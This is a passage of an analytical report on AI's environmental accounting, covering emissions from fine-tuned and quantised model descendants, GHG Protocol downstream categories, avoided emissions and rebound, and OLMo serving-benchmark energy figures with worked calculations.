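Users often change a released model before they run it. They fine-tune it, merge it with another model, or quantise it, which means storing the parameters at lower precision so that the file fits on cheaper hardware. They then upload the result for others to download. Making and running these modified models both use electricity.

Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write mostly about training models. They argue that many small training runs can together have a larger footprint than the original one, and propose a voluntary public record called Data and Impact Accounting. Anyone who publishes a model would state the hardware, how long it was used, the estimated water use, the grid's carbon intensity, the estimation method and the parent model. A dashboard could then add up the footprint of a whole family of models.

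In a worked example, someone fine-tunes the smallest Llama 3 model for four hours on one A100 chip, using 1.76 kWh and causing 0.70 kg of emissions. Meta, which developed Llama 3, reported about 2,290 tonnes for the original training of the family's first two models, more than three million times as much.

Full fine-tuning takes more computing, and Raza and colleagues put the total for Llama 3's descendants at 0.5 to 3 times that of the original training. Their own inputs don't support this. They cite 146 documented descendants, which each needed 1 to 500 GPU-hours. Even if all of them needed 500, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the 7.7 million used for the original training. Reaching half the original total would take 7,700 descendants at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be many undocumented descendants, but that is a guess.

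A much larger count also suggests that descendants add little to training emissions. In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) estimated the training emissions of 5,227 models, each with more than 5,000 downloads, on Hugging Face, the most widely used site for sharing models. They started from developers' disclosures of emissions or energy use where these existed. For the other models, they estimated the amount of computation and multiplied it by the chip's energy per operation, the PUE, an allowance for restarts and the local carbon intensity. For language models, they estimated computation mainly from the number of parameters and training tokens.

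Total emissions up to August 2025 were about 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, give or take 24,000. Fine-tuned models caused about 4,000 tonnes, or 7%. They used far less computation than the other models but emitted more per unit of it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to smaller, less efficient computing sites.

The method is reasonably accurate where it can be checked. For 292 models with usable disclosures, and with the most extreme errors excluded, about three quarters of the estimates were within a factor of two of the developer's own figure. Some errors are still large. The estimate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 1,010 tonnes, but the disclosed figure was 1,900. Nearly half of the repositories in the initial pool gave almost no information about their training, so their estimates depend on averages from similar models.

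For descendants, the main weakness of *Hugging Carbon* is its threshold of 5,000 downloads. Hugging Face has more than two million repositories, and most small fine-tunes would be among those with few downloads. *Hugging Carbon* also leaves out failed runs and experiments, and it excludes quantised copies because making them is not training. The 7% figure is therefore a fair estimate for popular models but weak evidence about the rest.

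Neither work measures inference. This is a serious gap for Category 11, because a quantised copy is very easy to make and may then run on many laptops. Wang and colleagues note that their formula would also work for inference, given the power and speed of the hardware, the batching, and the computation per token. That would give emissions per token, but somebody would still have to count the tokens, a difficulty Morrison and colleagues also met when they simulated the use of their own models. Raza and colleagues suggest combining standard energy tests with usage figures volunteered by hosts and model-sharing sites. Hosts have real token counts, but for copies on private machines there would be only download numbers.

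The record would also depend on people filling it in, which they rarely do now. Raza and colleagues checked ten models on Hugging Face, five originals and five descendants. The developers of all five descendants named the parent model, but none disclosed their own model's GPU-hours, energy, carbon or water. Ten is a small sample, but Wang and colleagues found environmental figures of any kind in fewer than 0.2% of repositories. Some of those figures were wrong; the page of one text-moderation model listed its training emissions as 0.04 grams, about what a GPU causes in one second.

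Totaling a model family's footprint also differs from preparing a company's emissions accounts. A merged model has two or more parents, so it would appear in several family totals. This double counting does little harm on a dashboard, but if two developers each had to report the model, they would need a rule for dividing its footprint, and the GHG Protocol has none for digital products.

### Should the original developer answer for it?

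One argument for counting is that the developer influences emissions whenever anyone runs the weights. It chooses the number of parameters, how many of them each token activates, and how long the model tends to reason before it answers. Levy and Azim report that the use phase causes 56 to 80% of life-cycle emissions in information technology as a whole, so accounts that stop at release would leave out most of the emissions the design affects. People who run the model on private phones and home computers don't keep emissions accounts, so no one connected with the model would report that electricity unless the developer did so under Category 11.

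Consistency is another reason to count the use of released weights. Otherwise, a developer that runs its model in its own data centre could publish the weights, let other firms host the model, and report a large fall in emissions without saving any electricity.

Developers who argue, as some software companies do, that they don't control the machines only move the emissions to Scope 3. According to SAP's *Environmental Data*, for example, the company still reports the emissions of data centres where it rents space, but in 2025 it moved them from Scopes 1 and 2 to Category 8 of Scope 3, on the grounds that it does not control the centres' energy purchasing or metering.

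A better objection is that the developer's influence ends on the day of release. A carmaker can recall a car and a hosting company can replace a model, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. This favours lifetime counting, which would assign the whole footprint to the year of release, when the developer could still have influenced it, although that is also when the developer knows least about how people will use the model.

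A developer's Category 11 total can also mislead. If an efficient open model replaces a wasteful one on a million machines, the developer's total rises even though electricity use falls. An inefficient model that no one downloads adds almost nothing to the total. GHG Protocol notes that, under both ways of counting, only per-unit figures show how well a product performs. The reporting burden would also be uneven, because a listed company would report while the individuals who publish many of the fine-tuned versions would not.

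These objections apply more to publishing a single large total than to reporting in general. The current standard already encourages companies to publish the average energy efficiency of their products, the annual emissions from using them and their expected lifetimes, and to name and justify any products they leave out. A developer could do most of this for released weights now. It could report the energy used per million tokens on named hardware at a stated batch size, and either give a range for total use or, if it has no basis for one, explain what is missing. The original developer's figure could reasonably cover quantised copies, since they are the same model in a smaller file. If somebody else has heavily retrained the model, the original developer has much less to do with the result, and the duty to report belongs more naturally with whoever retrained it.

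## Which other effects of deployed models count as downstream?

Besides the data centre's electricity, answering a request involves networks to carry it, a device on which the user reads the answer, and servers that the operator eventually scraps. People then act on the answer, which can raise or lower emissions elsewhere. Under the present rules, very little of this belongs in a developer's downstream Scope 3. Part of it is upstream, part is already in the customers' accounts, and the effects of acting on an answer mostly appear in the accounts of whoever acts.

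### Networks, storage, devices and disposal

Llopis-Garcia excludes several parts of the chain from the emission factor because each adds less than 1% to a mid-sized model's footprint. These figures come from a document by Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), which accompanies a consulting firm's estimates for closed models.

| Part of the chain | Share of serving emissions |
|---|---|
| Storage on the provider's side | About 0.11% |
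| Networks outside the data centre | 0.17 to 0.43% |
| Disposal of hardware | 0.12 to 0.17% (0.38% in market-based accounts) |
| These three together, at their highest | 0.71% (0.92% in market-based accounts) |
| Networks inside the data centre | Reported as negligible for text, with no separate bound |
| Users' devices | No estimate |

The disposal share is higher in market-based accounts, presumably because contracts for clean power shrink the serving emissions in the comparison.

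For text, an estimator can safely leave out storage, outside networks and disposal. Together they come to less than 1%, while the uncertain inputs in Llopis-Garcia's method allow an error of −18% to +29%. Llopis-Garcia chose the 1% threshold after working out the sizes, but any threshold between 0.43%, the largest share left out, and 1.3%, the share for data-centre construction and the smallest one kept, would exclude the same items. GHG Protocol's draft revision would require companies to cover at least 95% of their required Scope 3 emissions, and these omissions would account for very little of the 5% they could leave out.

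These shares could be larger in other settings. The disposal share, like the embodied hardware share, rises on a cleaner grid. Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, gives a world average of 0.445 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 0.08 kg for Finland. If disposal equals 0.17% of serving emissions at the world average, it equals nearly 1% in Finland. Images and video, which Llopis-Garcia's method does not cover, put far more data through networks and storage than text does. Power grid losses change the result by more than 1% even for text, so Llopis-Garcia reports their effect separately.

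Most of these emissions are upstream for the companies that serve the model. GHG Protocol's slides from April 2026 put storage and network transfers that a software company buys from others in Category 1. Scrapped servers count as their owner's waste, which is also an upstream category. Only emissions from the user's own connection and device are downstream of the developer.

There is no settled rule on whether a developer should count emissions from users' devices and connections. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 TWG Phase 2 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a member of the working group calling users' connections the most contentious issue in accounting for digital products. Another member thought that a software supplier should treat emissions from a laptop's electricity use as at least partly direct emissions of its product, because people run the hardware to use software. A third warned that many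 companies wrongly believe every visit to their website creates Category 11 emissions. The members reached no decision at the meeting.

A user's device can use more energy than the accelerator that generates the answer. If a laptop draws 20 watts while its user spends thirty seconds reading an answer, it uses 600 joules, about six times the 95 joules that Chung and colleagues measured on the accelerator for an average chat response. According to Arcep, devices caused 50% of the carbon footprint of all digital services in France in 2022 and data centres caused 46%, which leaves about 4% for networks. Those figures include making the devices and predate the boom in generative AI, so they are a poor guide to the footprint of a single prompt, but they are a reason not to assume that the device share is negligible.

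A business customer has good reasons to leave devices out of its AI estimate. The electricity for its laptops is already in its Scope 2, so adding it to Category 1 would count it twice, and the laptops would probably have been on anyway. Arcep raises a different concern, that AI features may push people to replace working devices with newer ones. Whether a new phone is an effect of AI depends on whether its owner would otherwise have kept the old one, which can't be determined by metering.

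### Comparing the world with and without the product

An inventory, such as one based on the GHG Protocol's scopes, uses fixed rules to allocate past emissions among companies. A consequential estimate compares what happens with a product to what would have happened without it. Life cycle assessment has the same two approaches, called attributional and consequential. An attributional assessment of an hour of video streaming assigns it a share of the footprint of the device, the network and the data centre. Arcep's example of a consequential question is what happens when some shopping moves online. Deliveries replace car trips, which saves fuel, but easier shopping may also lead people to buy more.

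Suppose a building's owner installs a heating system controlled by an AI model, after which heating causes 90 tonnes of emissions a year and running the model causes half a tonne. The owner's inventory includes 90 tonnes in Scope 1, if the building burns gas, and half a tonne in Scope 3 Category 1. These figures are the same whatever the owner would have done without the system, but the consequential estimate depends on that alternative.

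| What the owner would have done without the model | Heating without the model | Heating with the model | Running the model | Effect of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old controls | 100 t | 90 t | 0.5 t | −9.5 t |
| Installed an ordinary programmable thermostat | 92 t | 90 t | 0.5 t | −1.5 t |
| Spent the money on a heat pump | 30 t | 90 t | 0.5 t | +60.5 t |

The same reasoning applies to oil. If a model makes extraction cheaper, the oil company's inventory includes the emissions from burning everything it sells, while the developer's includes only the emissions from inference. To find the model's effect, an analyst would have to estimate how much extra oil reached the market and how much less other producers sold as a result. That estimate could easily be thousands of times the footprint of the inference, but it would be far less certain.

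Effects also vary in real cases. Arcep describes a study of several digital technologies by ADEME, France's agency for ecological transition. Software that adjusts a power line's current limit according to the weather cut emissions in almost every configuration. Connected street lighting came out worse than having no digital system once ADEME included the risk of increased use. ADEME warned against scaling up such cases to a whole country. Arcep concludes that no study so far can show whether the net effect of generative AI is good or bad.

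### Would Category 16 reach AI services?

GHG Protocol's draft would let companies report some of what their customers do, in the proposed Category 16. Most of the category consists of "facilitated activities", which must meet three conditions:

- The company's services, products or infrastructure enable, initiate or influence the activity.
- The company never owns or directly operates it.
- The company earns "transactionally recorded economic value" from it.

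The draft is aimed largely at intermediaries, such as a broker who arranges a sale of fossil fuel. The broker's whole fee depends on the sale, but the broker never owns the fuel, so the existing categories have no clear place for its emissions.

A developer that sells an oil company access to a model for planning wells would meet the first two conditions. The payment condition is less clear, because the developer charges for tokens whether or not the customer finds oil. But the draft's examples include advertising whose price does not depend on results, so the fee apparently doesn't have to depend on the outcome. The open-ended list also includes software licences and "non-energy-linked service providers". GHG Protocol suggests in a footnote to its April slides that the downstream emissions of services are likely to count as facilitated activities.

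Paid AI services would therefore probably qualify. Weights released for free are harder to classify, because the entry on licences fits them but the developer may earn nothing from their use. If the electricity used to run the weights belongs in Category 11, it would stay there, because Category 16 covers only what the other categories leave out.

Reporting would be optional for AI developers unless an industry standard or a law required it. The working group considered making it compulsory in some cases, such as when facilitated activities bring in more than 20% of a company's income, but kept it voluntary because the category is new and complex.

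The GHG Protocol offers no method for calculating these emissions either. A company that reports them should include the activity's full life-cycle emissions, and may separately publish a portion proportional to its economic share of the activity. This approach might work for a firm whose only product is a tool for planning oil wells. For a general model, "influence" could cover almost everything customers do with it, from writing invoices to designing aircraft, and the developer sees little of that activity. The reported total would therefore depend mostly on how broadly the developer defined "influence".

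Developers would also get no credit under Category 16 for emissions their models helped avoid. In the heating example, the developer would report the building's remaining 90 tonnes, whether the model had saved ten tonnes or none. A developer with a useful product for heavy industry would therefore have a strong reason to leave the category blank.

### Avoided emissions

If the owner would otherwise have kept the old controls, the heating system avoids ten tonnes of emissions a year, or 9.5 after subtracting the model's own footprint. The developer may publish that estimate, but the 2011 standard requires companies to keep avoided emissions separate from their Scope 1, 2 and 3 figures.

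One reason is that the saving is already in the owner's inventory, where Scope 1 has fallen from 100 tonnes to 90. If the developer, the sensor maker and the installer each subtracted the same ten tonnes, their accounts would show another 30 tonnes of reductions that never took place.

Subtracting avoided emissions would also mix actual emissions with a comparison to a hypothetical alternative. A developer whose servers caused five tonnes of emissions could subtract ten avoided tonnes and report minus five. It could lower the figure further by assuming a higher-emitting alternative, without changing anything in the building or the data centre. An auditor can check an electricity bill but not what the building's owner would have bought instead.

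The draft repeats the prohibition for some financial products in Category 16. A short seller, who profits when a company's share price falls, may not report avoided emissions if that company's business shrinks.

GHG Protocol is also considering a report made up of four separate statements. The inventory would remain the main required one, and the other three might be optional. GHG Protocol staff said at the April meeting that the separation is partly meant to stop companies from adding the statements together. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the future standard could introduce reporting on the consequences of action to cut emissions. The standard might then recognise avoided emissions, reported alongside the inventory but still not counted in it.

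### Companies' claims that AI cuts emissions

Technology companies often argue that AI will save more emissions than it causes. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) collected the most prominent of these claims and classified each by type of AI and supporting evidence. Only 26% cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Others relied on weaker sources, such as corporate websites.

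These percentages measure how well companies support their claims, not whether the claims are true. A company can cite a paper that doesn't fit its case, or leave out a good one. The most prominent claims may also be worse supported than the rest, because they are often written for publicity. Sorting claims by type and strength of evidence takes some judgement, and Joshi, a clean-energy analyst, openly criticises the expansion of data centres.

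The result about types of AI matters more for inference. Most of the claimed benefits came from what Joshi calls traditional AI, meaning older machine-learning tools for narrow tasks such as classifying images. Joshi found no example of a consumer system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. A search of prominent claims can't prove that there are none. But if a small forecasting program makes a wind farm more productive, that saving is not evidence about a chatbot's footprint, even if the same company sells both.

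Stern and colleagues (2025), cited by Arcep, are more hopeful. They think AI can help reduce emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and light vehicles, but doubt that market forces alone would direct it to those uses. Their argument concerns what AI could do under suitable policies, so it doesn't conflict with Joshi's finding that companies offer little evidence for their claims.

### Growth in total use

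Cheaper inference may lead people to use more of it. This rebound effect can cancel part or all of the saving from a more efficient model. If a new model halves the energy per request and the number of requests stays the same, electricity use falls by 50%. If requests rise by half, it falls by only 25%, so the rebound cancels half the expected saving. If requests triple, electricity use rises by 50%, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox.

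Raza and colleagues distinguish direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound. In direct rebound, people send more requests because each costs less. In indirect rebound, a company spends the money it saved on something else that causes emissions, such as flights. Economy-wide rebound comes from higher productivity, which increases output in general. Raza and colleagues are particularly concerned about open models, because nobody coordinates the people who adapt and run them, and nobody can see their combined footprint.

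*AI Infrastructure Carbon Accounting* (2026), a post on the blog tianpan.co, reports that energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, apparently in Google's Gemini apps. Improvements to the models account for a factor of about 23 and better use of the hardware for 1.4. At that rate, total energy would rise only if the number of similar prompts grew more than 33-fold in a year. But people can also switch to uses that take more energy. In Chung and colleagues' tests, a reasoning response took on average 25 times the energy of a chat response, so a user who switches to reasoning can undo most of the efficiency gain without sending more prompts.

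Total electricity use is rising nonetheless. Llopis-Garcia reports that the International Energy Agency expects AI-focused data centres to use more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 465 terawatt-hours. The agency therefore doesn't expect efficiency gains to stop the growth, but its forecast doesn't show how much of the growth is rebound. Some of it may have other causes, since models have become more capable, companies have added them to products whose users never asked for them, and investors have paid for data centres ahead of demand. Some of the electricity also goes to training.

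Arcep gives the example of OpenAI's free image generator, which so many people used to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that OpenAI had to limit its use. This is good evidence that a price of zero encourages use, but weaker evidence of rebound, because OpenAI could have made the service free without any gain in efficiency. Measuring rebound properly requires knowing how use responds when only the cost of running the model changes. This is difficult because prices, models and features all change within months, and energy is only one part of the price.

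Companies don't need a separate entry for direct rebound. The electricity for extra requests is already in the accounts of the server's operator and its business customers, so adding an estimate of rebound would count it again. A developer could still help readers by publishing energy per request beside total energy use. If energy per request falls while the total rises, use has grown faster than efficiency, but readers can't tell from these figures alone how much of that growth came from cheaper inference.

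## How does a serving benchmark give an estimate of other people's inference?

A developer that can't see how other people run its released weights can still run a serving benchmark. It runs the model on its own machine, sends it a fixed set of requests, and records the speed and the energy used. Dividing the energy by the number of requests gives the energy per request.

Morrison and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind on OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's family of small open-weight language models. In 2025 they presented the results as "partial estimates of Scope 3 carbon emissions and water consumption". It is one of the few attempts by a developer to estimate the footprint of other people's use of its weights, and the published tables are detailed enough for a reader to repeat the calculations.

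### The set-up

The test ran a serving program called SGLang on one Nvidia H100 chip in the institute's cluster in Texas. Every model received the same 2,400 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The prompts averaged 225 to 250 tokens and the answers 190 to 230. These averages varied slightly between models because each model splits text into tokens differently.

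Morrison and colleagues sent the 2,400 prompts in three ways. In one run, all the prompts arrived at once, so the chip could fill its batches from the start. In the other two, they arrived at random, averaging eight a second in one run and one a second in the other. These arrivals followed a Poisson distribution, the usual model for people who act independently. At an average of one a second, about 37% of seconds bring no request and 26% bring two or more.

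A program called CodeCarbon recorded only the energy the GPU used for active inference. The results are a lower bound because they leave out the server's processor and memory, as well as overheads such as keeping the model loaded while idle. Morrison and colleagues converted energy to carbon using the Texas cluster's carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh, although people who download OLMo may run it anywhere.

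### Energy per request

These results are for OLMo 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The published table gives the energy of each run and the seconds per 100 requests, and the other columns are calculated from these by multiplication and division.

| Arrival of requests | Energy for all 2,400 | Length of run | Energy per request | CO2 equivalent per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.018 kWh | 88 s | 0.0075 Wh (27 J) | 0.0025 g |
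| 8 a second | 0.049 kWh | 309 s | 0.020 Wh (74 J) | 0.0068 g |
| 1 a second | 0.358 kWh | 2,413 s | 0.149 Wh (537 J) | 0.050 g |

For the last row, the calculation is:

Energy per request = 0.358 kWh ÷ 2,400 = 0.000149 kWh, or 0.149 Wh

Carbon per request = 0.000149 kWh × 0.332 kg per kWh = 0.0000495 kg, or about 0.050 g

A model answering the same prompts on the same chip used about 20 times as much energy per request when requests arrived one per second as when they all arrived at once. At the slower rate, average power was only 27% lower but the run took 27 times as long, and energy is average power multiplied by time. A chip working on only two or three requests at a time still has to fetch the model's parameters for every token, so it draws a lot of power for little output.

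Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, where they sent ShareGPT prompts to a model with 27 billion parameters on two newer Nvidia chips. Raising the rate from 1 to 16 requests a second increased the chips' combined power only from 662 to 802 watts, and the whole server's energy per output token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules, a factor of 3.2. Nearly all of that saving came by eight requests a second, when the chips were close to their maximum output. Between one and eight requests a second, OLMo 2 7B's energy per request fell by a factor of 7.3. The OLMo test probably gained more because a small model on an H100 still had spare capacity at eight requests a second. It answered about 27 a second when all the prompts were already waiting.

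The size of the effect therefore depends on the model and the hardware, so an estimator shouldn't apply the factor of 20 to other models. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), seven configurations on a server with eight H100 chips used on average 6.6 times as much energy per token when handling one request at a time as under the benchmark's normal load, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5.

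One request a second comes to 86,400 a day, which would be a busy load for a small company's server. A server that answers a few hundred a day would use even more energy per request, especially if its idle time is counted.

Suppose the institute learned that other people send OLMo 2 7B 500 million requests a year. On these figures, their emissions would be about 25 tonnes if every server were as lightly loaded as in the slowest run, and 1.2 tonnes if every server were full. A developer that doesn't know who runs the model can honestly report only this range.

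### Model size

Multiplying each run's energy in kilowatt-hours by 1,500 converts it to joules per request, which makes the models easier to compare. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, but it uses only about one billion for each token. The other three models are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token.

| Model | All at once | 8 a second | 1 a second |
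|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 6 J | 57 J | 248 J |
| OLMoE (1B active, 7B in total) | 9 J | 56 J | 227 J |
| OLMo 2 7B | 27 J | 74 J | 537 J |
| OLMo 2 13B | 50 J | 86 J | 579 J |

The 13B model has nearly twice the parameters of the 7B model. It used 83% more energy when all the requests came at once, 16% more at eight requests a second, and only 8% more at one request a second.

When all the requests are waiting at the start, the larger model takes longer to finish them, 158 seconds against 88, and the chip draws about the same power throughout. When requests arrive gradually, their arrival rate determines the length of the run. At one request a second, every model in the study took between 100.5 and 100.8 seconds per 100 requests, so the models could differ only in average power, which was 534 watts for the 7B and 576 watts for the 13B. The larger model takes longer over each answer, so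 more answers overlap and the chip can share each fetch of the parameters among more requests. This probably offsets part of the extra work.

Size still matters when a model is small enough to leave the chip idle. At one request a second, OLMo 1B averaged 246 watts, less than half the 7B's power, presumably because it often finished before the next prompt arrived. At that rate, OLMoE used slightly less energy than the dense 1B model and 42% as much as the dense 7B, which takes up about as much memory as OLMoE. But with full batches, OLMoE took 1.7 times as long as the 1B model to answer the same prompts. In a large batch, different tokens need different experts, so the chip may have to fetch most of OLMoE's seven billion parameters.

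Part of a request's energy does not vary with the amount of work. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), this fixed "floor" made up a median of 51.6% of the energy per request. It made up 79.1% when the chip handled one request at a time and the answers were very short. Fixed energy use of this kind reduces the relative difference between a large model and a small one.

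Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives a simpler rule based on benchmarks. For the same number of tokens, a model's footprint is roughly proportional to its size. The rule is close to the OLMo results for full batches but far from those at one request a second, so it is a reasonable guide for a large host but not for a private server.

A model's design also affects energy use more when batches are full. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has more parameters than OLMo 2 7B but used 39% less energy when all the prompts arrived together. Morrison and colleagues think this is due to grouped-query attention, which makes the key-value cache smaller. At one request a second, the saving was 7%. A more efficient model can therefore save little electricity when people run it on underused machines.

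### Break-even with training

To find how many requests it would take for inference to match training, Morrison and colleagues divided the training emissions by the emissions per request. For OLMo 2 7B, training caused 52 tonnes:

52,000,000 g ÷ 0.0495 g = about 1.05 billion requests

That is the result at one request a second. With all the requests sent at once, the break-even point is 20.9 billion.

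| Model | Training emissions | Break-even at 1 a second | Break-even, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 18 t | 0.86 billion | 21.7 billion |
| OLMo 2 7B | 52 t | 1.05 billion | 20.9 billion |
| OLMo 2 13B | 101 t | 1.89 billion | 22.1 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 420 t | 9.12 billion | 276 billion |

The break-even point depends on training emissions as well as energy per request, so a high one doesn't necessarily mean that a model is efficient to run. Llama 3.1 8B's is about nine times that of OLMo 2 7B at the slow rate, even though their energy per request is nearly the same, because training Llama caused eight times the emissions. The two training figures aren't quite comparable, since Meta assumed that its chips drew full power throughout training, while the institute measured the power. A wasteful server lowers the break-even point because it uses more energy per request.

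Converting requests into chip time removes most of the gap between the two columns. One H100 serving OLMo 2 7B at one request a second would need 33 years to answer 1.05 billion requests. With full batches, it would answer 20.9 billion in about 24 years. The two times are similar because the chip's power changes little with load. So inference overtakes training after about 24 to 33 chip-years, or about a year's use of thirty chips, however many requests they answer. Hosts that know how many GPU-hours they use to serve a model could apply this threshold without counting prompts.

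Morrison and colleagues thought that production systems could reach a few billion requests within weeks or months. At about 200 tokens an answer, 1.05 billion requests is about 210 billion tokens, and they report that the largest providers generate up to hundreds of billions of tokens a day. But those providers are also the most likely to fill their batches, so the higher break-even point applies better to them. Their traffic is also a poor guide to OLMo's, since OLMo has far fewer users.

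Estimates by different developers are hard to compare because their assumptions differ so much. Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues (2026) describe a family of Arabic models in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a text that appears to date from about 2022. They assumed that an Nvidia A100 handled one request at a time, generated 72,000 tokens an hour and used 517 Wh in that hour, including cooling. That gives 26 joules per token, so generating three billion tokens would take as much energy as training the largest Noor model, which has 13 billion parameters. At 200 tokens an answer, that is 15 million answers, less than a hundredth of the number for OLMo 2 13B. The gap arises partly because the institute trained OLMo 2 13B on 5.6 trillion tokens, compared with 150 billion for Noor, which took over ten times the energy. The institute also measured only about a ninth of the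 energy per output token assumed for Noor, even at its slowest rate.

### What the break-even leaves out

The 52 tonnes cover only the final training run. Before that, the institute's 375 experimental and failed runs with models of this size emitted another 65 tonnes, though several 7B models benefited from those runs. Across all the OLMo models in the study, development added 159 tonnes to the 312 from final training. Adding a proportional share of the development emissions to OLMo 2 7B's total raises its break-even point at one request a second from 1.05 billion to about 1.6 billion requests.

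Emissions from development have since grown. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) studied Olmo 3, the next generation, which includes reasoning models. The whole project caused about 4,251 tonnes of emissions, of which the final training runs caused 647. Most of the rest came from development, with smaller amounts from generating training data and making the hardware. A break-even point based on the whole project would be more than six times as high as one based on the final runs.

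Longer answers, by contrast, reduce the number of requests needed for inference to overtake training. While training Olmo 3's reasoning models, the institute had them write practice answers that averaged over 10,000 tokens, about fifty times the length of those in the OLMo simulation. If users received answers that long, and each token took the same energy, inference would overtake training after about one-fiftieth as many requests. It would probably take even fewer, because fewer requests fit in a batch when answers are long, so each token would use more energy.

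Counting emissions from making the hardware hardly changes the result. At the institute's rate of 0.013 kg per GPU-hour, manufacturing adds 8.7 grams to the 118.9 grams for the slowest run of OLMo 2 7B, or 7%. Training emissions would rise by about 5%, so the ratio between the two stays almost the same. Including the rest of the server may change the ratio more, because its power varies less with load than the chip's does.

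The calculation also assumes that users' electricity is as clean as the institute's. If all of OLMo 2 7B's users were on a grid half as carbon-intensive as the one in Texas, they would have to send twice as many requests to match the emissions from training.

Even a perfect break-even figure could not be entered under Category 11, because it is a threshold and not an amount of emissions. OLMo 2 7B may have passed a billion requests in its first year or may never reach that number. Mistral AI has proposed the ratio of inference to total life-cycle impact as a related indicator that depends on actual use. The ratio is meant to check that the impact of training has not gone to waste. Mistral AI suggests that companies track it internally and publish it only if they wish.

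### Checking the tables

The published break-even figures agree with the energy and training columns. Some of the inputs are less tidy.

In the inference table, carbon is energy multiplied by 0.332, with no separate step for the cluster's PUE of 1.2. Either Morrison and colleagues left the PUE out, or the "GPU Power Usage" column already includes it.

The second explanation, that the column already includes a PUE of 1.2, is more likely. The training table lists 157 MWh for OLMo 2 7B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the institute's technical report on the models, gives 131 MWh for the GPUs alone, and 131 × 1.2 is 157. The inference runs also support this explanation. OLMo 2 13B used 0.033 kWh in 158 seconds when all the prompts arrived together, an average of 750 watts, but the cluster's H100 chips run at 700 watts. Dividing by 1.2 gives a plausible 625 watts. If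 the PUE is already included, multiplying the column by it again overstates the footprint by 20%. If it is missing, emissions per request at the slow rate rise from 0.050 to 0.059 grams, and the break-even point falls to about 875 million.

The water column contains a clearer inconsistency. At one request a second, OLMo 2 7B consumed 0.533 litres for 0.358 kWh, or 1.49 litres per kWh. The caption of the longer appendix table also gives 1.49, but the main table's caption, the methods section and the training table use 1.29. At 1.29 litres per kWh, the run would have consumed 0.462 litres, or 0.19 millilitres per request instead of 0.22. The institute trained and tested this model in the same cluster, so water and carbon should have the same break-even point. The printed water figures put it at 0.91 billion requests instead of 1.05 billion only because the training and inference figures use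 different factors.

The training table lists 230 MWh and 101 tonnes of emissions for OLMo 2 13B, but at the stated 0.351 kg per kWh, 230 MWh would produce only 81 tonnes. Walsh and colleagues give 257 MWh for the GPUs and a PUE of 1.12, which together make 288 MWh and 101 tonnes. The 230 MWh may come from dividing 257 by the PUE instead of multiplying. The energy figure therefore looks too low, but the emissions and the break-even point look sound.

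Rounding also matters for the smallest numbers. Llama 3.2 1B used 0.003 kWh when all the prompts arrived at once, but the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035 kWh. Its published break-even of 258 billion requests could therefore be between about 220 and 310 billion. All of these problems have a much smaller effect than the request rate, so they don't change what the study found.

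### Limits of the simulation and later reports

Morrison and colleagues call their assumptions simplistic. They kept SGLang's default settings and did not test quantised copies, other methods of choosing each token, or devices without a GPU. These gaps matter more for a small open-weight model than for a large hosted one, because laptops and phones are among the places people are most likely to run it. A phone that writes a message for immediate use cannot batch requests, so none of the three arrival patterns represents it.

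The prompts were short, and the OLMo models accept less text than some of the other models compared. Morrison and colleagues warn that this could give OLMo an unfair advantage with much longer inputs, though they doubt that it affected their results. The steady average rates are also a simplification, since real traffic rises and falls over the day.

The models are also old now. The institute has replaced OLMo 2 with Olmo 3, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters. The joule figures in these tables should not be used for a current model, but the method still works and the effect of the request rate persists on newer chips.

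Developers have published little of this kind since. Morrison, Smith and Strubell improved the energy accounting by multiplying GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, but they studied the making of Olmo 3, not its use by others. Mistral AI reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer from its own assistant, Le Chat, but gave no separate figure for weights that other people run. Many developers disclose less. Raza and colleagues checked five original models on Hugging Face and found an energy figure for only one and no water figures.

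The test takes too little time and energy for that to be the reason. For OLMo 2 7B, the three runs together took 47 minutes on one chip and used about 0.43 kWh.

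## How well does a benchmark match real service?

Most serving benchmarks measure only the accelerators' energy. A commercial service also uses electricity for the rest of each server, for idle machines kept ready in case demand rises, and for cooling. Analysts can correct for these by multiplying the benchmark figure by a factor for each. Differences in chips, batch sizes and prompts are harder to correct for, because providers rarely publish these details.

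### From accelerator energy to facility energy

Llopis-Garcia uses this chain:

Facility energy = accelerator energy × host uplift × idle uplift × PUE

The host uplift is the energy a whole server uses divided by the energy its accelerators use. The idle uplift is the energy used by all the servers assigned to a model, including idle ones, divided by the energy used by the busy ones. PUE then adds cooling and power losses.

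The table gives figures for 1,000 output tokens at each step of the chain. It starts with 0.4285 joules per output token, the average for five mid-sized open-weight models on H100 chips, which includes the energy for processing the prompts.

| Step | Factor | Plausible range | Energy for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | – | – | 0.119 Wh |
| Rest of the server | 1.50 | 1.43 to 1.88 | 0.179 Wh |
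| Idle capacity | 1.10 | 1.05 to 1.20 | 0.196 Wh |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.09 to 1.45 | 0.236 Wh |

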